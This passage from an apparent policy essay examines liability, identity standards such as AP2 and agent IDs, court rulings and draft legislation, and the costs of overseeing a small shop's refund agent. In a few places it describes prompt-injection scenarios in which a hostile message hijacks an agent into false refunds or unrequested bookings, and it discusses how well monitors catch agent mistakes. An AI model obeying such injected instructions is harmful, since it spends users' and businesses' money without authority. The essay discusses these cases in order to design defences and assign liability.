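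The effect could easily be smaller in practice. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses is unlikely to make it less safe because of a European rule on hiring. Its customers may also be unable to tell how safe the model is, which would weaken the developer's reason to invest in safety even without regulation. On the other hand, the specialist in the game can always make up for the developer's neglect by spending enough, whereas a 12-person start-up may be unable to fix a biased model at all. Laufer and colleagues have no data from real companies, so their result is better evidence that regulators should check how developers respond to downstream rules than that the AI Act will backfire.

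## Standards for identifying agents and authorising their payments

A law that makes a provider or deployer pay for harm doesn't help a victim who can't find out whose agent caused it. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI lab after the July break-in, but the agents carried nothing that identified which one. Even when the company is known, if an agent buys a $2,000 plane ticket, the user, the airline and the bank may still disagree about what the user had authorised. Engineers and standards bodies are therefore developing identifiers for agents and signed records of the permissions people give them.

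### What an identifier would contain

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose IDs for agents similar to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. Each ID would contain at least a unique number for one "instance" of an agent, meaning a copy that works for a particular user and has its own memory and tools. Thousands of people may use the same product, and a shop that catches one of them running a scam should be able to block that person's agent without blocking everyone else's.

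The ID could also link to a person or company that is responsible for the agent, and carry certificates about how it works. The dental clinic's scheduling assistant might have an ID showing that it can read calendars but not medical records, and that a receptionist approves cancellations. The clinic's name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

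Chan and colleagues leave open who should vouch for which claims about an agent. Users, deployers and outside auditors could all do so. A cryptographic signature lets another company's software check who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The assistant's provider knows which tools the assistant has, while only the clinic knows whether the receptionist reads the requests. Certifiers can also do a poor job. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

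Existing technology only partly identifies agents. When a user lets an agent log in to a shop, the shop can trace the agent's actions there to the user's account. But the login works only for that shop, so an agent that cheats three shops looks like three unrelated customers. Internet addresses don't reliably identify agents either, because they change and several people can share one.

An ID is also useless until other companies recognise it. A shop that serves both people and agents can't just require one, because an agent without an ID can pretend to be a person. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a reason to use a separate interface by making it faster or less restricted than the one for people. They warned that this had to happen before agents learned to use ordinary websites well, which many can now do.

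### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to prove that a purchase matches a user's instructions. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Suppose the user who wanted a Japanese cheesecake asks an agent to buy ingredients for up to $60 while she is at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

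1. The agent turns her request into two "open mandates", which set limits on what it may buy and how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. She reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, which no language model may control.
3. The agent fills a basket costing $48, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
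4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate to pay for that basket and sends it, with her open mandate, to whoever supplies her payment details, such as her bank. If the payment is within her limits, the bank releases the details.
5. The shop checks the basket against her other mandate and takes payment through its payment processor.
6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The closed mandates include a hash, a short string calculated from the signed basket. Any change to the basket changes the hash, so the agent can't get approval for flour and cream cheese and then spend the money on a flight. If it tried to buy the $2,000 ticket openly, the bank and the airline would both have to refuse because of the $60 limit. Ordinary code has to make these checks because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. If the user is present, she can approve the finished basket herself.

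The shop sees the basket, but only those of the user's limits that it needs to check. The shop and the agent may hold the purchase record, while the agent, bank, card network and processor may hold the payment record. An investigator has to combine the two to reconstruct the purchase. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to retrieve them. It also doesn't list the user among those who can supply them, so she may depend on her agent's provider for a copy.

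### Who pays for the wrong purchase

AP2 produces records that others can use as evidence when deciding a dispute. These records would indicate who is responsible only in some cases.

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a $2,000 ticket despite the $60 limit | The airline and bank accepted a purchase outside the limits | Whichever of them skipped its check |
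| The user approves a basket with the wrong cheese | Her signature on that basket | The user, unless the screen misled her |
| The agent writes the limit as $600 and she signs it | Her signature on the wrong limit | Unclear |
| The agent buys $58 of cream cheese and nothing else | A purchase within her limits | Unclear |
| The shop delivers the wrong goods | An order that differs from the delivery | The shop |

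According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an outside summary, an earlier version of AP2 included an illustrative liability table that distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from those the user had not. The agent was to be responsible only if it got an important decision wrong, which leaves open who would pay on its behalf.

Legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most of these older rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, so they are awkward to apply when the customer authorised an agent but not that particular purchase.

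| Rules | Ordinary protection | A mistaken purchase by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | The customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use | The customer may owe everything if the agent appeared to have authority |
| US debit cards | The customer owes up to $50 after promptly reporting a lost or stolen card, and more after a delay | A customer who gave someone access usually pays until they tell the bank to stop it |
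| EU payment law | The bank refunds unauthorised payments, less up to €50 in some cases | The result depends on whether the customer consented, and gross negligence can make the customer pay everything |
| Card networks | The buyer's bank can reverse a payment for fraud, non-delivery or misdescribed goods | A poor choice by the buyer's own agent fits none of these well |

Under American debit card rules, a cardholder who lends a card to a friend generally bears the loss if the friend spends more than agreed. This is the nearest comparison to an AI agent that overspends, but it isn't settled whether courts will treat software like the friend. The card networks' rules mainly divide losses between banks and shops. For example, if the bank has confirmed the buyer's identity with an extra check, a fraud loss usually falls on the bank instead of the shop.

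A signed mandate could help or hurt a user who disputes a payment. If she signed a $60 limit, the mandate is much better proof than her word that she didn't authorise a $2,000 ticket. But if the agent spends $58 on cream cheese she didn't want, her signature makes it harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

Refunding small mistakes would often be cheaper for the agent's provider than arguing about them. If one purchase in 1,000 is wrong and can't be returned, and the average price is $50, refunds would cost five cents per purchase. The provider could add that to its fee, and paying the refunds would give it a reason to make the agent choose better. Expensive purchases such as plane tickets would need a refund cap or insurance.

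### Purchases that pass through several agents

Suppose a user asks company A's personal assistant to book a three-night hotel stay for no more than $300. The assistant passes the job to company B's travel agent, which uses company C's booking agent. The user gets a non-refundable room for $900. If every company signed a record of the instructions it passed on, an investigator could see that A had written "$300 in total" and B had written "$300 per night". Without B's record, A and C could both say they had followed their instructions, and nobody could show where the limit changed.

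The current version of AP2 doesn't cover the transfer of mandates from one shopping agent to another. Ordinary logins don't solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues point out that a login token can't link an agent to the helpers it creates, whereas an agent ID could.

Longer chains are more likely to have a missing record. If each of five companies keeps usable records 95% of the time, independently of the others, a complete set exists only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Srinivasan's proposal to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is responsible would help in the other 23% of cases. In the hotel example, A would have to compensate the user unless it could show that B had changed the limit. A could also refuse to pass jobs to companies that don't keep records, which an ordinary user can't do.

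A common record format would also help companies follow Reid and colleagues' advice to narrow permissions at each handover. If B's agent can use a company credit card, a malicious message might cause it to book a room the user never asked for. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack. Software at each handover can compare the new permissions with the previous ones, but only if the companies record them in the same format.

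### Who writes the standards

Several bodies are working on common formats, and the companies that sell agents have a large part in all of them.

| Standard | Who develops it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on agent identity | A US government agency, with comments from industry | Identifying agents and limiting their access |
| Model Context Protocol | A foundation backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block and others | Connecting agents to tools and data |
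| Agent2Agent | The Linux Foundation, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others | Letting agents find each other and exchange tasks |
| AP2 | Google and its payment partners | Authorising purchases |

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, which it had created, to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google had given Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation earlier that year. An agent that uses Agent2Agent publishes a "card" with details such as its provider, its skills and how to log in. The card helps other agents find the right company, but neither protocol determines who pays when a task goes wrong.

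NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) in February to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' identity and security. That month it also asked for comments on a paper about identifying agents and controlling their access, and received more than 600 responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). More respondents preferred adapting existing identity standards than inventing new ones.

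In August, NIST warned that companies were repeating old security mistakes with agents, such as sharing passwords, granting overly broad access and relying too much on human approval, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The token in the PocketOS case is an example of overly broad access.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. People should step in when the stakes rise. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record the agent's actions in a log that the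 agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

None of these standards is binding by itself. NIST's guidance is voluntary, including the ten practices for AI incidents that it issued with two security agencies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work. But a court could ask why a provider ignored NIST's advice on passwords, as it could with Singapore's framework, and a bank can contractually require shops to use AP2.

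### Whether a website can refuse an agent

An agent that identifies itself honestly is easier to block. This was the core of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. It also objected that Comet's user-agent string, a label that browsers send to websites, didn't show when the assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have used the label to block the assistant.

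Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal hacking law, the CFAA, and California's similar law, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states lifted the ban, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

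The judges were also wary of interpreting a criminal law too broadly. If Perplexity's access was illegal, customers who used the assistant might be guilty of helping it break the law. In September the court again refused to let Amazon block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to access Amazon's site, and Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service. The judges decided only whether the evidence so far justified a temporary ban, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the outcome might differ if an AI company's own servers contacted the website directly. That design choice, which a shopper wouldn't notice, could determine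 whether the company faces a hacking claim. Developers may therefore route agents through customers' computers to avoid such claims, even where another design would be safer.

### The AI AGENT Act

The office of Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) in June, and Warner introduced the bill on 21 July. The draft would give agents a right of access to large online services and attach duties to that right. Anyone who uses a service with more than 50 million American customers could appoint an agent to shop or manage an account there on the same terms as a person.

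The service would have to provide an interface for agents. It could turn away agents that were unregistered, repeatedly facilitated fraud or failed reasonable security standards. If it rejected an agent on security grounds, it would have to tell the agent's provider and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) why, and probably give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Services could charge heavy users a fee in proportion to the cost and risk of serving them.

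In return, providers would have to register with the FTC. Their agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' instructions and reasonable expectations, act as carefully as a prudent person would and keep records. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. Company B in the hotel example would owe the user a duty of care even though the user had never dealt with it. But if users had to give permission at every handover, they could end up approving the requests without reading them, as they do with other prompts.

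No contract could waive these duties, so a disclaimer like Company Y's in Singapore's example wouldn't release the provider from them. However, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, the bill doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The FTC could fine or deregister a provider for a pattern of violations, but a user whose agent bought one unwanted plane ticket wouldn't necessarily get a refund. The bill would also create a working group on losses from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but only to protect businesses and the government.

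The draft bill also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before using a home-made agent to reorder printer ink. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser, as Comet's assistant does. If such agents remained legal and unregistered, a provider could avoid the bill's duties by having its agent work through the user's browser.

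### Privacy and the power of large platforms

Giving registered agents access, as the bill would, makes sense because it removes a reason to disguise them. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and Perplexity argues that Amazon wants shoppers to see its advertising, which an agent ignores. If Amazon could refuse any agent for any reason, labelling agents honestly would mainly help it exclude competitors. Amazon has a fair interest in stopping agents that commit fraud or overload its site, and the bill would let it do so if it gave reasons.

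A registry can also concentrate power. AP2 lets shops and banks accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers, and whoever controls such a list can keep a small company out of the market. Warner's draft would bar the FTC from recognising a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but three large companies could still each supply a third of a body's revenue.

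The privacy risk grows as one identifier covers more activity. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, shops can combine their records to learn what its user reads, buys and asks about. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked records to work out which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites. People who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, could be in danger.

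An agent could instead show a different number to each shop, with an intermediary able to link the numbers if a court ordered it. This would prevent routine tracking but make it harder for shops to notice that one agent was cheating them all. It seems reasonable to accept that drawback for ordinary purchases and, as OpenAI's paper suggests, to let banks and others require identification when the stakes are high. Reading a public web page shouldn't require an identifier.

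Warner's draft would let users tell an agent to delete its records, which would protect users from snooping but could destroy evidence that a shop or an injured third party needs. One solution would be to let users delete their searches and conversations at any time, but to keep the signed mandates and receipts until the deadline for disputing the payment has passed. A hotel that received a fraudulent booking could then prove who had authorised it without seeing the user's other requests to the agent.

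## A small firm's agent: what the practices cost and who can share the cost

Signed records, tests, monitors and approval steps all take money and staff time to set up. A large company can spread the expense over millions of tasks, but for a small one the same precautions can cost more than the agent saves.

This example uses an invented online clothes shop and illustrative figures. The shop has ten employees and an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a month. For each request, the agent looks up the order, decides whether to pay and emails the customer, for a total of 6,000 actions a month. The shop pays a model developer $2,000 a month to run the agent. Doing the work by hand would take employees about six minutes per request, or 200 hours a month, which would cost $6,000 at $30 an hour.

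### Full and cheaper precautions

A $50,000 evaluation costs $500 a task if the agent does 100 tasks, and 5 cents a task if it does a million. The shop's agent handles 24,000 requests a year, so such an evaluation would add about $2 to the cost of each request in the first year.

Other costs grow with use. Running a monitor on a model as large as the agent's could add $2,000 a month, while using a model at a tenth of the price would add $200. Reviewing all 6,000 actions at two minutes each would take 200 hours, the same time it would take to handle the refunds without an agent. Reviewing one in 20 would take ten hours.

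| Practice | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside evaluation: $50,000 once | 300 old requests with known answers: 15 hours ($450) once |
| Monitoring | Large model: $2,000 a month | Small model: $200 a month, plus time spent on alarms |
| Review | Every action: $6,000 a month | One action in 20: $300 a month |
| Approval | Every decision: $2,000 a month | The 60 refunds over $200: $60 a month |

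Shavit and colleagues note that an agent is a benefit only if it is worth more than it costs to set up and operate safely. With the large monitor and a review of every action, the shop's agent would cost $10,000 a month to do $6,000 worth of work. If a rule required both, the shop would have to drop the agent or break the rule.

### Whether the cheaper versions catch enough

Suppose the agent gets 1% of requests wrong and each mistake costs the shop or the customer $60 on average. At 20 mistakes a month, the losses come to $1,200. A large monitor that caught 90% of the mistakes would cost $2,000 and prevent $1,080 of losses, so it would fail the Hand rule. A small monitor that caught half would prevent $600.

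The small monitor costs more than $200 because somebody has to check its alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the agent's correct decisions, the shop gets 99 false alarms a month along with ten real ones. Checking them all at five minutes each takes about nine hours, which costs $270. The monitor is still worth its total cost of $470, but it wouldn't be if it caught fewer than about 40% of the mistakes.

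The shop might not buy the monitor even then. Half of the losses might come from refunds the agent wrongly refused, and customers bear those unless they complain. The monitor would then save the shop only $300 a month, less than it costs.

Detection rates depend on the kind of mistake, so a rate measured elsewhere would be of limited use to the shop. A monitor that is good at spotting hidden instructions may not catch a refund on a sale item, which the shop doesn't allow. The shop could plant wrong decisions among old requests and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 50 out of 100, its true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If it flags 10 out of 20, the range is about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to tell whether the monitor pays for itself. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, and a monitor can miss the same things the agent misses.

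Random review is poor at finding isolated mistakes. A reviewer who checks one action in 20 would find one of the month's 20 mistakes on average, and would find none in about 36% of months. Repeated mistakes are much easier to find. If the agent misread the rule on sale items and got 200 actions wrong, the reviewer would see about ten. The shop would already have paid those refunds, but it could correct the agent before the next month.

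A firm with a single agent has some advantage in overseeing it. An opinion article in the Observer suggests that a person can read the output of five agents, but can only sample the output of 30, and with 300 has only the log to review. It recommends naming, for each system, one person who has the authority to change it or shut it down, which a ten-person firm can do for free.

Rare, expensive failures call for limits on what the agent can do. Suppose a customer's message hijacks the agent, which pays out $60,000 in false refunds over a weekend. A monitor that misses half of all mistakes is weak protection against that. The shop normally pays about $4,000 a day in refunds, so a limit of $6,000 a day in its payment software would keep the weekend's losses to $12,000. Likewise, an agent that can open only the order a customer has asked about can't leak the whole customer list. These limits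 take a few hours to set up and work even if nobody notices the failure, but the refund limit may delay genuine refunds in the busy weeks after Christmas.

Together, the cheaper versions of monitoring, review and approval would cost about $830 a month, including the time spent on alarms. Including the model, the shop would spend about $2,830 instead of $6,000. On these figures, it can afford reasonable protection against everyday mistakes, but a large claim from customers could still ruin it.

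### How contracts move the risk

Customers will usually seek compensation from the shop first. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), the tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site. If the shop's agent promises a refund that the shop's rules don't allow, the shop may have to pay it.

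The shop may then struggle to recover the money from its supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that under many contracts the business that buys an agent bears the risk of its actions. Unless the customer negotiates hard, suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Many also tell customers not to rely on its outputs, and an agent's outputs include its actions. A bank may negotiate better terms, but a ten-person shop usually has to accept the standard ones or find another supplier.

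The "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright reported without naming the provider appears to be Meta's. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes terms under which business customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. A business that disagreed would have had to stop using Meta's products commercially. But Meta paused the new terms before they took effect (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). The pause followed press coverage and a letter from two senators, according to Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026). The controversy was about Meta's right to collect data from businesses' websites, so the liability clause could easily return.

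OpenAI's *Service Terms*, as they stood in June 2026, similarly make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the actions and settings they choose and for the output based on them. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* made business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that the outputs were accurate and suitable. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* don't use that phrase but leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. The shop therefore pays for the reviewer's hours and bears the loss if it chose too few.

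Liability caps leave the shop more exposed. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits or data. Major AI providers typically set the cap at that level, according to Reworked. For the shop, 12 months of fees is $24,000. Suppose the agent emails order details to the wrong people, and 1,500 customers win $100 each. The shop owes them $150,000 and must bear at least $126,000 of that itself. It may recover nothing, because it would first need a valid claim against a supplier that had promised very little.

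An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party sues them. Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against intellectual property claims, so its indemnity wouldn't help with leaked addresses. Even a broader indemnity wouldn't stop the shop's own customers from suing it.

The customer may also have to indemnify the supplier. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required customers to cover third-party claims about applications they had built on OpenAI's models, and the 12-month cap didn't apply to this indemnity. Suppose the 1,500 people sued OpenAI too, and it spent $40,000 on lawyers and $60,000 on a settlement. If a court enforced the clause, the shop would owe another $100,000. National Law Review warns that a business whose Meta agent misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp could face its customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

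Some suppliers accept more of the risk than others. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* compares several contracts, though the company sells a service that tracks changes in such terms. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, foreseeable or not. The data company Splunk appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers are responsible for misuse, wrong settings and missing oversight. Splunk's terms match responsibility to control more closely, since a customer can change its settings but can't repair Splunk's software.

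Suppliers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability to some extent. A developer that charges $2,000 a month can't study every shop's refund rules, and unlimited liability might lead it to raise prices or refuse small customers. This is a good argument for making the shop responsible for its own settings, but a weaker one for making it responsible for faults in the model. If such faults cost 10,000 shops an average of $100 a year each, the developer could compensate them all by charging each shop about $8 more a month.

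A law could stop suppliers from using standard contracts with small firms to exclude liability for their own defects. Australia already prohibits unfair terms in such contracts, but a shop may still have to persuade a court that a term is unfair, which could cost more than the refund it wants.

### Testing once for many firms

Much of the shop's expense comes from doing work alone that thousands of similar firms also need. If the company that sells the agent ran one $50,000 evaluation for 500 customers like this shop, it would cost $100 per customer. The company could also turn on a daily refund limit and approval for large payments by default, which would protect shops that never read the manual.

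The main objection is that one default doesn't suit everyone. A furniture seller whose ordinary refunds exceed $200 would have to approve nearly all of them and would soon stop reading the requests. A provider might prefer too many approval steps, because it can more easily blame a customer who approved the action. The provider's tests also can't show how the agent will handle a particular shop's customers and data, so the shop still needs its 15 hours of testing.

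Free public test kits, like the one Singapore released in October, save firms from designing tests from scratch. A shop would still have to provide staff time to run the tests and add its own refund rules. Developers can also tune their agents to a public test, which can improve scores more than performance in real use.

A trade association could run a shared testing service. If 200 clothes shops split the cost of a $50,000 evaluation, each would pay $250. Many of the tests would be useful to all of them, such as whether an agent applies the law on returns correctly. But a shop that didn't pay could still find out which agent did best and buy it. If only 20 shops paid as a result, each would owe $2,500. Public funding would solve this problem, but taxpayers who may never use an agent would bear the cost.

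Certification lets the shop rely on a check that the provider has paid for. If a certificate costs $20,000, a provider with 500 customers can recover it by charging each $40, but a start-up with ten customers would have to charge each $2,000. Certification can therefore protect established providers from competition. Certifiers also have a reason to be lenient with companies that pay them, as the example of TRUSTe suggests. A certificate can go out of date as soon as the provider changes the model, and certifying every update would multiply the cost.

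### Lighter duties for small firms

Governments can also ask less of small firms, as the EU does with its simpler paperwork and lower fines. But harm doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. The ten-person shop holds the addresses of thousands of customers, while a company with 5,000 employees might use an agent only to book meeting rooms. If the shop leaked the address of a customer hiding from a violent former partner, the customer would be in as much danger as if a large company had leaked it.

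Duties could depend instead on how many people an agent can affect, how much money it can move and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The shop would then need a refund limit and restricted access to customers' details, but probably not a $50,000 evaluation. However, somebody would have to assess the risk, and a busy owner may underestimate it. A regulator could help by publishing a short list of common tasks and the precautions each needs, although new uses would appear faster than the regulator could add them.

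The two approaches can be combined by basing paperwork on a firm's size and precautions on the risk. Small firms would still have to forgo some uses. A ten-person firm shouldn't use an agent to advise patients on doses of medicine if it can't afford to test the agent properly.

### What insurance can and can't cover

Insurance works best for losses that are rare and too large for the shop to absorb. Suppose the shop has a one in 500 chance each year of facing the $150,000 privacy claim. Its expected loss is $300 a year, and an insurer might charge $450 to cover that loss plus its own costs and profit. The shop can afford $450 much more easily than $150,000. It would gain little by insuring against the 20 small mistakes a month, because it would pay the insurer's overheads on top of a predictable expense.

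The shop may wrongly assume that it is already insured. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they may not pay for a leak of addresses. A cyber policy is more likely to pay, but an insurer could dispute whether an agent using its normal permissions caused a "breach". Professional liability insurance may pay for customers' financial losses from bad service, depending on how the policy defines the service.

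Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A shop that renews without reading the changes could lose cover it had the year before.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer has to know how well the tool worked at the start, so the shop may need test results before it can buy such cover. The cover may also be of little help with a fault the agent had all along.

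An insured shop has less reason to be careful. Insurers can reduce this problem by making the shop pay the first $5,000 of any claim, or by requiring a refund limit and proper logs before they offer cover. These conditions could spread good practice to firms that no regulator will inspect, if insurers know which precautions work.

Insurers face a harder problem when many firms use the same model. Suppose 1,000 shops each pay $450 a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer collects $450,000 and pays about two claims, or $300,000, in an average year. If all the shops use one model and a bad update causes the same leak at every shop once in 500 years, the average cost is the same, but the insurer owes $150 million in a single year. It would probably exclude such events or cap its cover for them. The shops would then lack full cover when their supplier's 12-month cap also limits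 what they can recover.

Liability insurance also generally pays a customer only if the shop is legally liable, so where liability requires fault, it doesn't help customers who are harmed even though the shop took reasonable care.
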